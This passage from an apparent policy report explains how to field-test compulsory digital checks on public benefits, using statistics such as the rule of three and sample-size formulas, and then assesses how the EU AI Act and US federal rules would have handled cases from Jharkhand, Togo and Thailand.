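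Finding people who are missing from the list takes a *household listing*. Interviewers pick neighbourhoods at random, knock on every door, write down who lives there and compare the names with the district's records. If they meet 1,000 people over 70, of whom 60 are not on the list, about 6 per cent of the entitled population would go without the grant even if the software worked perfectly.

Interviewers will not reach everyone in the sample. Suppose they look for 1,000 people and find 900, of whom 45 cannot get the grant through the new system. The failure rate is 5 per cent among those found, but for the whole sample it could be anywhere from 4.5 per cent, if all the missing people would succeed, to 14.5 per cent, if none would. *Missing data as data* makes the same point about burglaries. If 99 per cent of a city's people report none, burglary must be rare, but if only 10 per cent answer,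 that conclusion is much less certain. The interviewers should go back for the missing hundred, because someone who is in hospital or staying with a daughter may well have trouble with the payment too.

Participants should use their own phones, because lending them one removes a condition the test is meant to cover. Payment agents should likewise use their own machines and connections. Ordinary staff should run the check during normal opening hours while the testers watch, and some visits should fall on the busiest days. In Thailand, nurses photographed dozens of people an hour, and Google would have learned little about those conditions by watching an unhurried technician on a quiet morning.

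Throughout the test, the district keeps paying everyone the old way, so nobody loses the grant if a check fails. It could also send each participant a small extra payment through the new system, then visit them at home a week later to ask whether the money arrived. The system's log is a poor substitute for asking. In Jharkhand, for example, the machines recorded more grain than households said they had received.

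### When nobody fails

A test in which everyone succeeds does not show that the system works for everyone. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen people all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and it gives 95 per cent confidence. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a more general formula for small pilots because it lets researchers choose the confidence level.

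| People tested, none of whom fails | The true failure rate could still be | Residents affected, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 1,400 |
| 60 | 5% | 500 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |

Officials in Rajasthan tried their pensioners' app on at most 20 people. Even if they had picked all 20 at random and all 20 had passed, the app could have failed 14 per cent of pensioners, or 84,000 of the 600,000 in Jaipur. (The rule of three, an approximation, gives a slightly higher figure of 15 per cent.)

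The rule counts only failures that the test could detect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing evidence about medical harms, advises readers to ask, when a study finds no harm, how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many people they studied and for how long. A one-month trial of face recognition could not show whether the system works for women whose faces change over a pregnancy.

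In most public programmes some people go without whatever the technology, so a field test is unlikely to find no cases at all. Drug trials have the same problem. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, calculated that if none of 1,250 patients had liver trouble, the true rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000. But about 16 cases were expected among that many patients, so the study included a comparison group to see whether the drug group had more. In Jharkhand, 15 per cent of households received nothing in a given month even before their shops had machines, so a test there also needed a comparison group.

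### Detecting a loss of two or three points

Suppose the district compares people on the new system with similar people on the old one. Let *p₁* be the share who go unpaid under the old system and *p₂* the share under the new one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] ÷ (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

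| Unpaid under the old system | Unpaid under the new system | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 1,100 |
| 5% | 7% | 2,200 |
| 15% | 18% | 2,400 |
| 15% | 17% | 5,300 |

The test in the last row needs 10,600 people, more than the district has over 70. The district would have to run the test jointly with its neighbours or accept that it could detect only larger losses.

The formula also assumes that people's results are independent, but neighbours share a payment agent and a phone mast. If *m* is the number of people interviewed in each village and ρ measures how alike their results are, the sample has to grow by a factor of

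1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

With 20 interviews per village and a modest ρ of 0.05, the factor is 1.95. The 2,400 people in the third row become about 4,700, spread over about 235 villages in each group. The Jharkhand experiment was small by this standard, with just under 4,000 households in 132 blocks, according to the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economic experiments. Its size helps explain why the evidence for its 2.4-point rise in households receiving nothing was only moderate.

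A large sample can still miss failures in a small group. If 300 of the district's 10,000 older residents are bedridden, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 30 of them. If a fifth of those 30 go unpaid, the overall failure rate rises by only 0.6 percentage points, which is easy to miss. Even if all 30 are paid, the failure rate among bedridden people could still be as high as 10 per cent by the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, written for people who monitor the safety of medicines, confirms that the rule applies to subgroups as well as to whole samples.

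The solution is to over-represent the small group in the survey and correct for this afterwards. Suppose the district visits 100 bedridden residents, of whom 40 cannot get the grant, and 900 others, of whom 45 cannot. The raw failure rate of 8.5 per cent exaggerates the problem. Applying each group's rate to its true size gives 300 × 0.40 + 9,700 × 0.05 = 605 people, or about 6 per cent. Without enlarging its planned survey, the district also learns that bedridden people are unable to get the grant eight times as often as others.

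The people running a field test have to decide beforehand which groups to examine. The obvious source is the list, drawn up before the system was built, of the conditions for using it and the people who don't meet them. In Jharkhand, such a list would have included households with unlinked ration cards.

### Pilots, parallel runs and staged rollouts

Three kinds of field test are common, and they find different problems.

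| Method | What it can reveal | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Small pilot | Faults that affect many people or sites, such as phones with too little memory | Rare failures, and problems that take months to appear |
| Parallel run (new check alongside the old route) | How many entitled people the new check would refuse, and who they are | Changes in behaviour once the check decides who gets paid |
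| Randomised staged rollout | Whether people receive less than they would have otherwise, whatever the reason | Effects of any change that starts everywhere at once |

A pilot is cheap and quick, and a district should always run one, but officials may treat it as permission to go ahead. India's nutrition ministry made its face check compulsory even though problems with passwords and phones had come up in its own pilot.

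The parallel run gives the most information for the money because it needs only one group of people. Each participant is paid by the old route and also tries the new one, so the district can see whom the new check would have refused. With 1,000 people and a failure rate of 5 per cent, the estimate is accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points. But because participants are paid whatever the new check's result, some may not bother to try again after a first failure, and staff have no reason to cheat. A parallel run in Jharkhand would have shown how many cards were unlinked, but not what dealers would do once the state began deducting unsold grain from their supplies.

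For a staged rollout, the district could draw lots to move half its villages to the new system this winter and the rest next winter. The effect is then

share unpaid in early villages − share unpaid in late villages

measured before the late villages change over. Because a lottery decided the order, differences in wealth or phone coverage should balance out if there are enough villages. With two villages the comparison would be almost worthless, however many people lived in them. This design allowed the Jharkhand economists to attribute lost rations to the machines.

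A staged rollout exposes people to real losses, so it should come after the other two tests, with an override already in place. It also tests only one change at a time. In Jharkhand, the state began applying the rule on unsold grain to every shop in the same month. If it had introduced that rule in stages too, far fewer people would have lost their food before anyone understood why.

### Conditions for release

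The cases suggest that before a public body makes a check compulsory, it should have an override that has worked in practice, publish a count of entitled people who were not served, and set a threshold for stopping the check.

Jharkhand's shops had an override in theory, so the district needs to test whether its own works in practice. It could switch off the text messages at 30 payment agents for a day and count how many residents get their money through the override, while an official stands by to pay anyone who doesn't. The test should also check how quickly the district refunds agents for payments they make by hand, because an agent who has to wait two months for a refund will not make many.

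The published count should start from the list as it stood before the launch:

people not served = people on the original list − people confirmed as paid − people who died, moved away or declined

If the list has 10,000 names, and 9,300 people confirm that they were paid while 150 have died, moved or declined, 550 are unaccounted for. A dashboard that counted only the 9,400 people who registered would show a success rate of 99 per cent. Finalising the list in advance also prevents officials from deleting names to raise the rate. Anganwadi workers say their supervisors have told them to delete names. The household listing provides a separate estimate for people who were never on the list.

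Suppose the district will launch only if it is 95 per cent confident that fewer than 2 per cent of residents would go unpaid, where anyone the override reaches counts as paid. The sample size then determines how many failures the district can accept in the test.

| People in the random sample | Most who may go unpaid | Chance that a good system passes (true rate 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 22% |
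| 300 | 1 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 79% |

Large tests also benefit developers, as the last column shows. A small sample protects residents equally well, but it would reject a good system about four times in five. Where the old route already fails 15 per cent of people, a limit of 2 per cent would block improvements, so the sensible condition is that no group does worse than before.

After the launch, stopping the system should require less evidence than starting it, because a false alarm returns the district to the old system for a few weeks, while a missed failure leaves people without their money. For example, interviewers could visit 200 randomly chosen residents every fortnight, and the district could return to the old system if more than ten are unpaid. If 2 per cent of all residents are unpaid, the chance of a false alarm in each round is well under 1 per cent. If the share has risen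 to 10 per cent, one round will detect it about 99 times in 100. Large failures are easy to find, such as the one in Jharkhand in July 2017, when the share of people receiving nothing jumped by 13 percentage points. Surveys of roughly 150 households before and 150 after could have shown that jump, or perhaps twice as many to allow for neighbours' similar results, but the state continued for four months.

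The district should keep its paper forms, trained staff and offices until the new system has met the condition for a full year, because a threshold is useless if there is no old system to return to. It should also name the official who must give the order to stop the new system.

The cost of field tests is modest, though it is usually raised as an objection, along with the delay to a useful service. In the Afghan study of aid targeting, assessing one household cost about $4. At that price, a parallel run with 1,000 people would cost $4,000. The 10,600 interviews in the largest comparison would cost about $42,000, or 0.4 per cent of the $10 million that Togo's rural programme paid out. Tests in remote villages would cost more.

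The stronger objection to field tests is that they delay help. During Togo's lockdown, a year of testing would have left hungry people without cash. An emergency programme can reasonably launch after a short pilot, since people have no earlier payment to lose, provided that someone then looks for those it missed. The same reasoning does not justify a short pilot for a new check on an existing benefit, because people are already being fed or paid without it.

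### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Two of its articles come close to requiring the kind of analysis described here.

Article 10 requires developers to examine their assumptions about what their data measure and represent, and to identify gaps in the data that would prevent them from complying. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* also requires the data to take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system. For an eye-screening model, that would plausibly include dim rooms and old cameras.

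Article 27 requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, the assessment must describe how, when and how often the organisation will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, what harm they risk, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The organisation must also send the results to the national regulator. A careful official would list people without phones among those affected, but another could list only applicants, and the article does not require a field test that would expose the omission.

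Many of the checks in the six cases would fall outside both articles. The Act's list of high-risk biometric systems, extracted in Statewatch's *Annex I*, excludes those whose "sole purpose" is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. One example in the European Commission's *Biometrics* is AI that confirms someone's identity so that they can use a service. Fingerprint checks in a ration shop and face checks at a nutrition centre seem to fit that description.

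The European Commission's *Essential Services* classifies systems that evaluate eligibility for public assistance as high-risk, so Togo's model would be covered. A lawyer might argue that a monthly face check also grants or denies a benefit, but none of the Commission's examples addresses such a check. The Commission was consulting on draft guidelines for these categories until 23 June 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*.

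These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force six days earlier, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets these dates:

| Kind of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems listed by use, such as those that assess eligibility for benefits | 2 December 2027 |
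| AI in products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that were in use before the duties began | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |

A benefits office that starts using an eligibility model in November 2027 could have until August 2030 to comply. The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to late technical standards, the late appointment of national regulators and the risk of much higher costs. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when the standards were ready, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), but the legislators chose fixed dates.

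### What US rules require

US federal agencies have had rules on managing the risks of AI since March 2024. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget director, sets out the current version. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to government services. Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes and write an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it for harm and for changes in how people use it, and give those affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. An agency that does not comply must stop using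 the AI.

This comes closer than the EU law to the release conditions above because it includes testing, a fail-safe where practicable and a duty to stop. It does not require tests to include people who cannot reach the system, so testing only existing app users might satisfy it. It also exempts small, short pilots that the agency's chief AI officer approves, and that officer can waive individual requirements. Systems that only follow rules written by people do not count as AI, which leaves out one-time passwords. The duties apply to the AI component, not to the service around it. In Togo, they would have covered the poverty model but not the decision to pay everyone by phone.

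Identity checks have separate guidance, whether or not they use AI. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025) cover how people prove their identity and sign in when they deal with government systems over a network. In *Digital Identity Guidelines*, Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues deal with proving identity and enrolling. Since their 2017 edition, the guidelines have included the *trusted referee*, a trained person who can help decide cases where people lack the usual documents. This is effectively an override, and it would suit a remote check that rejects someone with no driving licence, provided that person can find the referee.

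Agencies are also supposed to keep checking whether their identity systems work. ATARC's *Identity Management Working Group Implementation Guide* (2026), which explains how to apply the guidelines, includes continuous evaluation as a step and lists redress (a way to correct mistakes) among the key operational requirements.

### Which gaps the rules would have caught

The table applies the EU and US rules to the six cases as if they had been in force there. The classifications are inferences from the published definitions.

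| Case | EU AI Act | US federal rules |
|---|---|---|
| Jharkhand's ration shops | Probably outside, as identity verification | Might cover fingerprint matching, but not unlinked cards |
| India's nutrition programme | Probably outside, for the same reason | Would probably require testing and appeals for the face match, but not for the password |
| Identity documents | Outside for Uganda's card, which needs no AI, and probably for remote checks | NIST's guidelines would offer a referee for remote checks; nothing for a card shown at a clinic |
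| Togo's cash programme | High-risk, so the assessment might have raised the lack of phones | Would cover the model, but not payment by phone |
| Thai eye clinics | Probably high-risk as a medical product, so the data rules would apply but not the rights assessment | Would require realistic testing, which should have exposed the rejected pictures |
| Language models | Mostly outside, unless someone uses them for a listed purpose | Only where an agency relies on them for high-impact decisions |

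The rules would have worked best in the Thai clinics, where the problem was a mismatch between the AI and the room it was used in. They are weakest where a document or database entry is missing, as with Jharkhand's unlinked cards. To close this gap, a government could apply the same duties to any compulsory check on a public benefit, whatever technology the check uses.

Early evidence on compliance is mixed. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place or stop using the AI concerned. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 high-impact uses and had withdrawn or retired four others. The Department of Energy moved two uses out of the high-impact category, which freed them from the requirements. Both were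 versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, so the reclassification may well be correct. Several departments, including Health and Human Services and Homeland Security, had published no update. Agencies had rarely used waivers.

Some of this unevenness comes from the policy's design. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the memorandum leaves more to each agency than its predecessor did, which makes consistent implementation harder. A completed form shows only that an agency answered the questions. At the State Department, two high-impact uses met some of the requirements, but the public inventory gave no information about how to appeal.
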